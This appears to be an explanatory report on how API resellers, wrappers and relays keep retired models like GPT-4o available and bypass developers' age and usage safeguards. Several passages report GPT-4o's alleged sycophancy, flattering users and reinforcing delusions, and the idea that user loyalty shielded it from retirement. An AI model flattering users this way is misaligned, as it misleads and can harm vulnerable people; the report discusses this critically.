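# API resellers and wrappers as a gap in AI model retirement and usage policy

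## How requests reach a frontier model through an intermediary

API resellers and wrappers are businesses that give people access to AI models that another company trained. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other developers build the most capable of these, known as frontier models, and each developer decides when to retire its models and how people may use them. Many users never deal with the developer directly, but reach its models through a cloud host, a coding tool, a chat app under another firm's name or a discount seller. Each intermediary has some control over which model answers and under what rules, so the developer's decisions about retirement and use may never reach these users.

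A model is essentially its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that turn input text into a reply. The leading commercial developers keep their weights on servers that they or a licensed host control, so an outsider can send text to the model and receive text back but cannot copy the model. Other software exchanges text with the model through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets one program send requests to another. Each request includes an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the account for the developer to bill and, if necessary, block.

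A request also names a model. The name gpt-4o-2024-11-20 refers to a snapshot, a dated version that the developer does not change after release, while a short name such as gpt-4o can later point to a newer snapshot. OpenAI sorts its API models into three states. An active model has no announced shutdown date, a deprecated model has one but works until then, and a shut-down model no longer accepts requests through the standard API.

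Most requests open with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that an application places before the user's words. A cooking app might tell the model to stay on the subject of food and keep its answers short. Users rarely see these instructions. Microsoft describes the models it hosts as stateless, meaning they store nothing from one request to the next, so a program has to put together the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the new message every time. Whoever runs that program decides what the model reads, and API customers normally run it themselves. OpenAI, for example, set 30 November 2026 as the end of its service for storing reusable prompts and told customers to move the text into their application code.

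### Five routes for one message

A sixteen-year-old's question about how a hunting rifle works can reach the same model by five routes. These differ in who holds the account, who can tell that a teenager is asking, who can alter the prompt and who collects the money.

| Route | Account behind the request | Who can identify the user | Who can change the prompt | Whom the user or customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
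| Developer's own app | The user's, with the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Cloud platform | The business customer's, with the host | The business customer | The business customer, and the host if the customer connects data for it to add | The host |
| Router | The router's, unless the customer supplies a key | The router, or an application built on it | The router and any application built on it | The router |
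| Wrapper | The wrapper's | The wrapper | The wrapper | The wrapper |
| Relay | The relay's, or one the user knows nothing about | The relay, if anyone | The relay | The relay |

When the teenager uses ChatGPT, OpenAI's own app, OpenAI holds the account, writes the system prompt, runs the model and keeps the conversation. It can therefore read this question alongside earlier ones and whatever it knows or guesses about the user's age.

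A teenager might ask the same question through homework software whose maker rents an OpenAI model on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft runs the model in its own data centres and states that prompts and replies are not available to OpenAI, and that the hosted models do not interact with ChatGPT or OpenAI's API. Microsoft filters prompts and replies as they pass. When its software detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample for review, first by other AI models and then, where necessary, by authorised Microsoft employees. Some customers can apply to have this monitoring modified, which removes the human review, although automated review may continue. The account that Microsoft sees belongs to the homework company, and only that company has any record of the teenager.

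A router offers many developers' models through one account. OpenRouter, one of the best known, sends requests to over 400 models from more than 70 providers, according to Real Python's *OpenRouter*. Customers buy credits in advance, with a 5.5% fee on each purchase (minimum $0.80), and OpenRouter then charges the provider's price for each request without a markup. It passes each request to a provider and returns the answer. By default it logs the time, the model and the number of tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text), but not the text itself. A customer who already has an account with a provider can attach that account's key instead. If one provider returns an error, OpenRouter automatically tries the next. Where several hosts offer the same model, one person's consecutive requests may therefore go through different companies' checks. One option, now deprecated, let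 customers have OpenRouter run a web search for every message and add the results to the prompt.

A wrapper is an application built on someone else's model, like the homework software. It can reach that model through the developer's API, a cloud platform or a router, and each link adds a company between the user and the developer. The user sees the wrapper's name, pays for its subscription and may not know which model is answering. Cursor, a programming tool, is a large example. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August 2026, explained that OpenAI typically relies on custom contracts with partners of that size to secure compliance with its terms, and gave notice that it intended to end Cursor's contract on 12 November. OpenAI said it distrusted the new owner. It did not accuse Cursor's users of anything, but all of them stood to lose OpenAI's models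 inside the tool because Cursor held the contract and the account. A new deal has since reversed the plan, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026), which calls the tool Grok Build.

Relays forward requests in the same way, but without the developer's permission. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls them shadow APIs and defines them as services that give indirect access to proprietary models and offer it in regions where the developer does not. Such a service must also sell access on its own credentials or credits and leave its upstream route undocumented, so buyers cannot find out where the relay sends their requests. Whether any of the buyer's money reaches the developer depends on how the relay got its access.

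It is easy to underrate how much power an intermediary has, because the connection looks secure. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that encryption protects a message on its way from the user to the relay, and again from the relay to the next service, but the relay decrypts it in between. The operator can then read the question, rewrite the instructions, choose a different model or edit the reply. Users can see the reply and what they were charged, but usually not what the relay sent upstream. Some intervention is ordinary. For example, a service may convert one API's format into another's, reuse a stored answer or switch to a fallback that the customer has accepted.

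Wu and colleagues use the word "relay" for third-party services of this kind, whether permitted or not. This is technically justified, because a router that handles readable text could do everything a dishonest relay could. The differences are disclosure, permission and a company that someone can hold to account. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar line. They list a publicly documented route, a verifiable corporation, legal documents and service confined to authorised regions as marks of a legitimate channel, and they leave Azure and OpenRouter out of their count of shadow APIs. OpenRouter sells its own credits, which is one of their warning signs, but it discloses where requests go.

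Most intermediaries are lawful and developers permit them, with the exception of relays. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models openly. OpenRouter says it often has partnerships with the laboratories whose models it lists. OpenAI's *Business Terms* let customers use the API to build OpenAI's services into their own software, which allows for wrappers, a large part of what an API is for.

### Three layers of behaviour

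A model's answer to the question about the rifle depends on more than the model itself. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) separates training and testing from the monitoring of use after release. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, relays a similar distinction that OpenAI drew for intermediaries, between a layer of protection inside the model and another in the systems and people around it. To follow a message through an intermediary, it helps to divide the outer layer again, because part of it applies to every request that reaches the developer's API and part exists only in the developer's app.

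The innermost layer is the trained weights. Training teaches a model to decline some requests and handle others with care, and this behavior is part of the weights wherever they are deployed. A reseller cannot remove this layer, as Huxiu notes, but can use a system prompt to make the model noticeably stricter or looser within the range its training allows. A seller who quietly substitutes another model replaces this layer too.

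Separately from the model's weights, the developer runs checks on API traffic. Software scans requests for signs of misuse, people review what it finds, and the developer can suspend accounts. These checks apply to the account that holds the API key. When a request comes through a wrapper, that account covers all of the wrapper's users, and the developer can single out one of them only if the wrapper sends a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user. On a cloud platform, the host's checks replace the developer's.

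The app provides the outermost layer of safeguards. ChatGPT shows people in distress crisis resources for where they live, according to OpenAI's account of community safety. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported new rules in October that cut practical information about weapons for users under 18, which would apply to our sixteen-year-old. Such a rule requires an estimate of the user's age, but a model reached through an API receives only the text of the request. OpenAI classes parental controls and age prediction as product-level safeguards. ChatGPT's features don't carry over to other products, so outside developers need to build their own protections for teenagers, and OpenAI has published separate policies to help them.

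Only the developer's own app provides the model's weights, the developer's checks and the app features. A cloud platform provides the weights but replaces the developer's checks with the host's and omits the app features. A router or wrapper that connects to the developer's API keeps the weights and the developer's checks but not the app features, and the checks reveal more about the intermediary's account than about the person using it. A relay guarantees none of the three layers. It provides the weights if it serves the model it advertises, and the developer's checks may run, but on an account that gives the developer little or no information about who is making the request.

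A product that loses a layer can still be as strict as the developer's own app, or stricter. The homework company could write a system prompt that refuses every question about weapons, add its own age check and end up stricter than ChatGPT, or it could add no safeguards at all. The developer makes these choices for users of its own app, and someone else has to make them on the other routes.

### Two gaps

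The retirement gap exists because developers withdraw models one channel at a time, so a model withdrawn from one channel can remain reachable through another. GPT-4o no longer appears in ChatGPT, but OpenAI lists two of its dated text snapshots as deprecated, with a shutdown date of 14 January 2027, and any wrapper that calls them can keep offering GPT-4o until then. Much of this gap is deliberate, because businesses have built software on the models and need time to test replacements. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. Shutdown closes the standard API, but OpenAI says that some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for continued access afterwards.

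The usage-policy gap arises because the developer's rules on conduct formally apply to everyone in the chain, but the intermediary decides how far to apply them to users. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid using its services to expose minors to graphic violent content, whether through a wrapper or through ChatGPT. Enforcing this rule requires knowing which users are minors. On four of the five routes, OpenAI does not know this and depends on the intermediary to find out, pass the rule on and act when a user breaks it.

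Since 20 November 2026, services that let third parties use OpenAI's models directly have needed the company's prior approval. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) gives model routers and AI gateways as OpenAI's own examples. An application that only builds a model into its features does not need this approval, although the other rules still apply to it. The requirement therefore does not affect most wrappers, including any that a sixteen-year-old might use.

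Gaps in retirement and usage policy can both arise without anyone breaking a contract. A licensed host may keep selling access to a model after the developer has dropped it from its own app, and a wrapper that complies with its contract may never ask its users' ages. Both gaps can also occur in one product, when a wrapper combines an older snapshot with a permissive system prompt and offers customers a model and a style of response that they can no longer get from the developer.

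## How a model withdrawn from its developer's app stays available

The retirement gap is easiest to follow with GPT-4o, because OpenAI has withdrawn the model from one channel at a time and users have protested in the process. OpenAI released it in May 2024, and according to VentureBeat it soon became the default for hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. It handled text, images and audio in a single network, but many people grew fond of it for its warm, attentive manner. Critics say it was far too eager to agree.

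### The GPT-4o timetable

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and days later chief executive Sam Altman said that paying subscribers could keep the model (Fortune, 2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February, giving subscribers 15 days' notice, and it did not reverse this decision. The announcement said the API would not change for the time being (OpenAI, 2026).

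Business, Enterprise and Edu customers had a little longer. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI let them run GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up with its own instructions. The API offered four text versions of the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the end dates of the first two to be retired, and in October OpenAI set an end date for the other two.

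| Date | What OpenAI did | Where GPT-4o remained |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers | ChatGPT's paid plans; the API |
| 13 February 2026 | Removed it from ChatGPT | Organisations' custom GPTs; the API |
| 17 February 2026 | Shut down chatgpt-4o-latest, the chat-tuned version | Custom GPTs; three dated snapshots in the API |
| 3 April 2026 | Ended its use in custom GPTs | Three dated snapshots |
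| 23 October 2026 | Shut down gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Two dated snapshots; the third on Azure |
| 14 January 2027 (planned) | Shuts down gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Dedicated capacity, if OpenAI agrees to it; some deployments on Azure |

For the 335 days from 13 February 2026 to 14 January 2027, a ChatGPT subscriber who lost GPT-4o could get a version of it back by opening an API account or by paying someone who had one.

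An interval of this length is normal for OpenAI. It removed o4-mini, a small reasoning model, from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o and from the API 252 days later. GPT-5 also left ChatGPT that day and stays in the API until 11 December, 301 days later. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, but its main API snapshot stays available until 1 April 2027, 386 days later. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) noted that OpenAI also took GPT-5.5 out of ChatGPT on 14 October and left it in the API. A wrapper can therefore expect to keep selling a model for most of a year, and sometimes longer, after the app drops it.

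The first GPT-4o version to leave the API was chatgpt-4o-latest, the one closest to what ChatGPT users had been using. It was a text-only model tuned for chat, which VentureBeat describes as intended for development and testing. OpenAI announced its retirement on 18 November 2025, when it had not yet announced a date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The model stayed in the API for four days after GPT-4o left the app. The remaining API snapshots date from May, August and November 2024. A wrapper that serves one of them can truthfully call it GPT-4o, but a customer who remembers ChatGPT in 2025 may find that it answers differently.

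The replacement that OpenAI recommended for chatgpt-4o-latest did not last long either. OpenAI shut down gpt-5.1-chat-latest on 23 July 2026.

### Three months' notice where the policy promises six

OpenAI promises six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. The minimum is three months for specialised variants, such as those tuned for chat or for its Codex programming tool, and a preview model may get only two weeks. Most of GPT-4o's retirement fits these rules. The chat-tuned version had 91 days' notice, and the oldest dated snapshot had six months, from 22 April to 23 October. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) later reported that OpenAI had switched off older versions of GPT-4 and o1 on the scheduled day.

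OpenAI posted the last notice on 14 October 2026, 92 days before the planned shutdown instead of six months. Neither snapshot looks like a specialised variant. Digital Matters pointed out the discrepancy and noted that OpenAI gives no reason for it in its entry.

There is little evidence that OpenAI quietly used the policy's exception for safety or compliance concerns for GPT-4o, despite many complaints about the model's safety. The same notice covers GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI lists all of them under a heading about the GPT-4 series. This looks more like OpenAI is retiring an old product line than responding to one model's faults. OpenAI also gave short notice for two speech models, tts-1 and tts-1-hd, neither of which has a preview label. On 1 October it gave them until 6 January, which is 97 days.

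Housekeeping would be consistent with what OpenAI has said before. In April it told developers that it was retiring a batch of older models to improve reliability and make it easier to choose between models. This would explain why the models are being retired together, but not why they are being retired early, because the policy has no exception for housekeeping. OpenAI has not explained the early retirement.

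The policy also changes. In August it set no separate period for image models, but by November it had put them in the three-month class. OpenAI has made at least one other deadline earlier. *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports that the company had planned to stop accepting new jobs for fine-tuning (further training of a model on a customer's own examples) on 6 January, then moved the cutoff to 15 December. The January date for GPT-4o was still in place when Digital Matters checked on 26 November.

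### What happens at the deadline

When OpenAI retired models from ChatGPT, it moved users' old chats and custom GPTs to the nearest newer models, so people could continue a GPT-4o conversation with a successor. In the API, requests for a shut-down model fail, and the customer has to choose another. From 1 December 2026, Google instead answers requests for gemini-2.5-flash with gemini-3.5-flash-lite and charges the newer model's price, according to oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, a Japanese list of retirement dates.

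These differences matter to people who use a wrapper, but what they see depends on how its operator responds. Suppose a small company set up a chatbot on GPT-4o mini in 2024 and has not updated it since. Digital Matters warns that such a chatbot may stop working in January. If the operator switches to GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's suggested replacement, the price per token falls, but by default the new model reasons before it answers, which can make it slower and raise the total bill. The user may get an error message or find that the chatbot's personality has changed, possibly without any explanation.

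Customers may also be able to keep using a model after the deadline if OpenAI's sales team agrees to provide dedicated capacity. This generally means renting computers that serve one customer, whereas the standard API shares machines among many customers and charges each by the token. OpenAI does not give a price, a minimum commitment or a list of qualifying models with the offer.

A customer who rents dedicated capacity pays the full cost of keeping an old model loaded, including the hours when nobody sends a message, whereas users of a shared service split that cost. A bank that has spent a year validating a process on GPT-4o might find this worthwhile, but a wrapper would need many loyal subscribers or a few who pay a lot. Still, the offer shows that OpenAI can shut down a model without deleting it, since it can only rent out a model whose weights it has kept.

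### Cloud platforms keep their own calendars

A licensed host can retire a model later or earlier than its developer does. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* says that partners set the retirement dates on the platforms they operate, which can differ from the dates for Anthropic's API.

Azure is the most important platform for GPT-4o. In June 2026 Microsoft planned to retire all three dated snapshots on 1 October, but it has since postponed at least one. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027*, which drew on Microsoft's live schedule on 6 December, lists 14 January 2027 as the retirement date for the oldest, gpt-4o-2024-05-13. OpenAI closed that snapshot in its own API on 23 October, so Microsoft's customers get it for 83 days longer.

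The two newer snapshots are not among the 29 models that KBY Technologies counted as retiring between 7 December and the end of January. Microsoft has either already withdrawn them or will keep them beyond January. The second seems more likely, because it would be odd to drop the newer versions and keep the oldest, but this is an inference. OpenAI is also closing GPT-4.1 on 14 January, but Core42's *Model Deprecations and Retirements* lists it as available on the company's Compass platform until 14 April 2027.

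KBY Technologies also reports Microsoft's statement that retirement dates "aren't extendable", even though one such date has moved by 105 days. Presumably the statement means that customers cannot ask for an extension, while Microsoft can grant one to everybody.

Fine-tuned copies last even longer. OpenAI retires them together with the base model, but Microsoft keeps them available afterwards. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, presented this as a selling point and said that from April, Azure would be the only place where existing customers could keep fine-tuning the two models. According to the post, fine-tuned GPT-4o deployments would end on 31 March 2027, but by June Microsoft had moved the date to 1 October 2027. If that date holds, some fine-tuned version of GPT-4o will still be answering requests 595 days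 after the model left ChatGPT, although any such version will include whatever extra training its owner gave it.

Not everyone can use these late routes. Once a model is deprecated on Azure, Microsoft offers it only to existing customers, defined as Azure subscriptions that have deployed that exact version before. After retirement, every request returns an error. A reseller that deployed the May 2024 snapshot on Azure last year could therefore keep selling access until January, but a new reseller could not start there today.

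Amazon Bedrock has a similar rule. For models launched there since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* bars new customers once a model enters its final notice period, and existing customers may lose access if they go 15 days without using it. For models launched earlier, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises at least six months' notice before retirement, with extended access for active users after the first three months. Bedrock normally keeps its own retirement calendar, but AWS has agreed to follow OpenAI's schedule for GPT-6.1 Sol.

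| Provider | Minimum notice | What can outlast the end date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised and image models, possibly two weeks for previews | Dedicated capacity, in some cases |
| Azure | 60 days for generally available models, 30 for previews | Fine-tuned deployments, on a later schedule |
| Amazon Bedrock, models launched since 7 September 2026 | Six months or 45 days, depending on the model | A private arrangement with the model's provider |

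Anthropic gives shorter notice than OpenAI usually does. According to oaoage, it told customers on 30 September 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. Claude Opus 4.5 follows on 22 January 2027. Microsoft's June schedule had both models leaving Azure on 19 October, about six weeks before Anthropic's date for Sonnet and three months before its date for Opus. Those were preview listings and the dates may have changed since, but they show that moving to a cloud platform does not always give customers more time.

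In November 2025 Anthropic separately committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retirement and record any preferences they express, but not to act on those preferences. Anthropic could use the preserved weights to bring a model back one day, but preservation gives customers no access in the meantime, so a business that relied on Sonnet 4.5 still had to switch models by the end of November or find a host with a later retirement date.

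### Services for people who missed GPT-4o

GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT created a small market. The site gpt4oll says on its page *GPT-4o for all* that OpenAI "removed the model everyone loved", and offers the model through the official API with web search, file uploads and saved conversations. just4o.chat is aimed at the same customers, and users must accept some unusual risks under its terms. People could also turn to general services. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT users fear GPT-4o will soon be removed* suggested Poe, a Quora app that offers models from many developers.

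gpt4oll advertises itself as "Not a wrapper", though it plainly is one. It sells access in two main ways. For $4 a month, subscribers attach their own OpenAI API key and pay OpenAI separately for what they use. For $28 a month they get the highest usage limits on gpt4oll's own account.

OpenAI can act against an individual subscriber who brings a personal key, but on the $28 plan it sees only gpt4oll's account unless the site attaches safety identifiers. Neither plan includes ChatGPT's age prediction or parental controls.

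The usage limits reflect what the operator pays for the API. VentureBeat gave GPT-4o's API price in November 2025 as $2.50 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output. The operator pays for the earlier conversation again with each new message, so messages cost more as a chat grows. In a chat of 10,000 tokens, a 300-token reply costs 2.5 cents for input and 0.3 cents for output, or 2.8 cents in all. At that rate, a $28 subscription pays for 1,000 replies a month, about 33 a day, before the operator has covered any other expense. OpenAI halves the price of input it has recently processed, so the subscription can cover more replies, but someone who talks to GPT-4o all evening as a companion is still an expensive customer.

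OpenAI's approval rule of 20 November has made it less clear whether these sites need permission. Homework software with a model built into its features is exempt, but a site whose only appeal is access to GPT-4o is much closer to needing permission, even if it adds web search.

### Why a wrapper cannot bring back a closed model

All these services depend on somebody running the original weights. A wrapper holds its system prompts, its customers' conversations and an API key, but not the model. gpt4oll promises that a customer's chat history "never disappears", and it can keep that promise after January because the history is text in its own database. However, it could not rebuild GPT-4o from that text.

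A model remains available until every party with the weights stops serving it. For GPT-4o, those parties are OpenAI and its licensed hosts. Once OpenAI stops offering GPT-4o through its standard API, the remaining sources are dedicated capacity at OpenAI and whatever Microsoft still runs on Azure. A wrapper without access to either can't offer the model. It could instruct a newer model to write in GPT-4o's style or train another model on saved replies, but either would be an imitation. An outsider could run the original only if OpenAI published the weights or somebody stole them.

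A service named after GPT-4o may keep its name and customers after GPT-4o itself is no longer available. An honest operator would say which model the service now uses.

### The case for withdrawal

OpenAI said it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT because only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day and newer models now had the qualities people liked in it. According to OpenAI, complaints about losing GPT-4o had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and users could now choose a friendly style and adjust the warmth. The company also said that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people use.

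OpenAI's 0.1% figure probably understates GPT-4o's share among people who could choose it. After August 2025 only paying subscribers could select the model, but the figure appears to cover all users, including those on the free plan. If one user in twenty paid, for example, the share among subscribers would be 2%. Even 0.1% of every hundred million users is a hundred thousand people. But 2% is still a small group for whom to maintain a separate model, and OpenAI has to test, secure and find hardware for each model it keeps.

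The claim about successors has not held up well. Tom's Guide reported that some fans of GPT-4o did not accept GPT-5.1 as equivalent. Others came to like it, but OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT 26 days after retiring GPT-4o. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one contributor described GPT-5.1 as a proven assistant whose behaviour newer models had not fully preserved. OpenAI could fairly answer that people usually prefer what they are used to, and that a company that waited for every customer to agree would never retire anything. But that supports longer notice at least as much as it supports withdrawal.

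OpenAI's announcement left out the strongest objection to keeping GPT-4o. In November 2025, an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon called the model "insufficiently aligned" and said he hoped it would die soon. VentureBeat reports that he later apologised for the wording but stood by the reasoning. He thought training on human feedback had made GPT-4o prone to flatter users, mirror their emotions and reinforce delusions, all of which could feel like care. Lawsuits against OpenAI make related allegations about particular conversations.

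Some researchers go further and treat the campaign to save the model as a symptom of how it was trained. On this account, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give answers that people liked, people became loyal to it, and their loyalty then protected it from retirement. This doesn't require the model to have intended anything. The mechanism is plausible, but it is poor evidence that any particular user was harmed, because a person who valued GPT-4o for its usefulness would defend it just as a person it had harmed might.

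OpenAI's actions are also hard to justify on safety grounds. It removed GPT-4o from the app, where it could estimate a user's age and show crisis resources, but left the model in the API for another 335 days, where wrappers could offer it without either safeguard. For anyone who followed GPT-4o to such a service, protection may well have got worse. OpenAI's best reply is that most people don't follow. They open ChatGPT, find a newer model and carry on, and the need for a separate website and subscription puts off many of the rest. The net effect on safety depends on how many vulnerable users moved and what they found there, and OpenAI's usage figure doesn't measure either.

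### The case for continued access

The Keep4o campaign began in August 2025, when users gathered under the hashtag #Keep4o to argue that GPT-4o's tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency could not be replaced. Some used it for fiction or had built their work around it. VentureBeat cites New York Times reporting on others for whom it was a romantic partner or their main source of comfort. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, Dana called the loss of access irreversible and "mentally devastating". A week before the model's removal in February 2026, Altman appeared on a live podcast whose host remarked that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman replied that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept" and something to worry about more.

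If a company invites people to confide in a product and then withdraws it at 15 days' notice, their distress is a foreseeable result of its decisions and shouldn't be dismissed as sentimentality. The usual objection is that keeping the model available would deepen the harm of dependence, and for some users that is probably right. Those users need help to leave gradually, which neither a two-week deadline nor a year of unsupervised access through wrappers provides. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) attributes OpenAI's careful wording in January to users' attachment to the model.

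Businesses make a less emotional version of the complaint. In the April forum thread, developers objected that they had spent a disproportionate amount of time adjusting fine-tuned models that OpenAI was now retiring along with the original models. One said he would rather move to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models than fine-tune with OpenAI again. OpenAI can fairly respond that it publishes its notice periods and that no customer bought permanent access to a model. That defence is weaker for GPT-4o's last two snapshots, because customers who had planned around a minimum of six months' notice got three.

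Researchers also need old models so that they can repeat experiments and check surprising results. An experiment on gpt-4o-2024-08-06 tests one fixed set of weights, so nobody can repeat it once the last host stops serving that model. General claims about language models can still be checked using other models and published transcripts, but these are not enough for questions about GPT-4o itself, such as how often it encouraged a delusion and under what conditions. The people with the best reason to keep the model available for this research may be those who consider it dangerous.

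The most far-reaching proposal is for developers to release the archived weights of models they no longer sell. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run GPT-4o indefinitely, researchers could repeat experiments, and the model's admirers would not depend on OpenAI's schedule or a middleman's subscription. OpenAI has already published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which Microsoft also hosts, so it does not oppose the practice in principle. It would also be giving away a 2024 model that it has since replaced several times.

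However, releasing the weights could not be undone. It would remove every safeguard outside the weights, including the developer's ability to suspend accounts, and anyone could train away the model's refusals. If the complaints about GPT-4o are right, the harm comes from its ordinary conversational style, which would be just as persuasive on a private computer and much harder to notice. OpenAI may also have commercial reasons to keep details of the model's design private. A narrower arrangement would still be possible, in which the developer keeps the weights and runs the model on request for approved researchers. OpenAI can already serve a retired model to selected customers through its dedicated capacity, though for now they have to request it through the sales team.

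## Recreating an old or less restricted model on a newer one

A wrapper's operator who loses access to GPT-4o can still try to make another model write like it. The operator can describe a persona in the system prompt, import the user's old chats and memories, show the new model sample dialogues, or fine-tune it. The first three methods change only the text the model reads with each request, but fine-tuning changes its weights, so the operator needs either a copy of the weights or a developer that sells fine-tuning as a service.

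| Method | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona in the system prompt | Name, tone, length and format of replies, and to some extent how readily the model agrees | All the weights, and with them the model's knowledge, verbal habits and trained limits |
| Imported history and memories | What the model can mention about the user and earlier conversations | All the weights; old chats don't bring the old model's response to a new subject |
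| Sample dialogues | Phrasing and rhythm, for as long as the samples are in the request | All the weights |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, and so the model's default style and some of its judgement | The size and design of the base model, and most of what it had already learned |

Suppose a woman spent 2025 talking to Max, a companion running on GPT-4o who teased her about her tomatoes. A wrapper can tell a newer model that its name is Max and give it notes about the tomatoes and samples of how Max used to answer when she'd had a bad day. When she raises something the notes and samples don't cover, Max's answer will depend on the newer model's training.

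### What users carried over

Before GPT-4o left ChatGPT, users shared guides for recreating their companions on other models. The *AI Soulmate Seed Protocol* had a countdown to 13 February 2026 and seven steps for writing down a companion's personality, typical phrases, emotional patterns and shared memories. It suggested asking the companion to help with the answers. *Rob and Lani's Companion / ChatGPT Migration Guide v1.8* covers gathering the data, setting up the new platform, and then testing and adjusting. It opens with a warning that every model is different. *AI companion porting* uses extracts from the chat logs as the prompt, and it puts the time needed at about ten minutes. Some wrappers do part of the work for the customer, such as just4o.chat, which has an import option called "ChatGPT Clone".

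Memories are easy to move because they are text. The software developer Simon Willison describes ChatGPT's memory as a dossier on earlier conversations that the app uses in later ones, which he distinguishes from training. Another model can read the same dossier. But the user may have written little of it. Zafar and Zannettou analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without the user asking.

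Saved "GPT-4o" chats may also contain another model's replies. OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). The other model's replies are therefore most likely to appear in the exchanges that matter to someone with an AI companion.

Some people were satisfied with the result. One participant in *Large Language Lovers* (2026), an interview study, had moved a companion to Grok and found it much the same, "maybe a little less poetic". Another user, in *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), said a companion who started on GPT was now "running in Kindroid". But *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that Keep4o supporters consistently treated the companion and GPT-4o as inseparable. One wrote that without the model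 "he's not Rui".

### How close prompting gets

No published study appears to have compared an imitation of GPT-4o with the original. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) comes closest, but it compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's later models. If its title is right, a persona that tells a newer model to be more empathetic may not address what actually differs between the models. The rest of the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from experiments on imitating human writers and on models' tendency to agree with users.

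Samples help a good deal. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) had GPT-4o and other models write in the style of ordinary authors, then checked whether attribution software ranked the right author among its top five guesses. For Enron emails, GPT-4o succeeded 28.6% of the time with no samples and 59.7% with five. For Reddit posts, the rate rose only from 18.8% to 27.1%. This suggests that a few well-chosen dialogues would help a wrapper recreate Max more than a description of Max's character would, although casual writing, which is closer to a companion chat, was harder to imitate.

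Newer models still struggle to imitate individual writers. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, on short product reviews. Most had difficulty, and each kept favoring its own words and phrases. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but Gupta and Ishihara caution that copying an author's text can look like imitating a style. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) used GPT-4o as the impersonator and found what its title states.

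People may be easier to fool than software. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises IMPersona, an earlier experiment in which models impersonated participants in text conversations with people who knew them. Putting samples in the prompt worked poorly even with large models, but the experimenters found that impersonation was possible with limited data. The best predictors of detection were how often the two people texted each other and their previous use of AI. Someone who talked to GPT-4o every day for a year would score high on both.

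The underlying model also has its own habits, which persist under simple instructions. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained to tell which of five chat models, including GPT-4o, had written a reply. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. With four smaller models, it was right 96.3% of the time, falling to 93.0% when the researchers told the models to be brief and 91.4% when they asked for plain text. The researchers didn't tell the models to imitate one another, which would have been a harder test for the classifier. Still, if an instruction to drop all formatting barely hides a model's identity, a paragraph about Max probably won't hide it either.

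### Agreement is easier to raise than resemblance

Many complaints about GPT-4o concerned sycophancy, its tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how personal context affects this in 14 models, using 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. They compared each model's answers with and without added context:

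| Context added before the message | Average change in undeserved agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| That profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |

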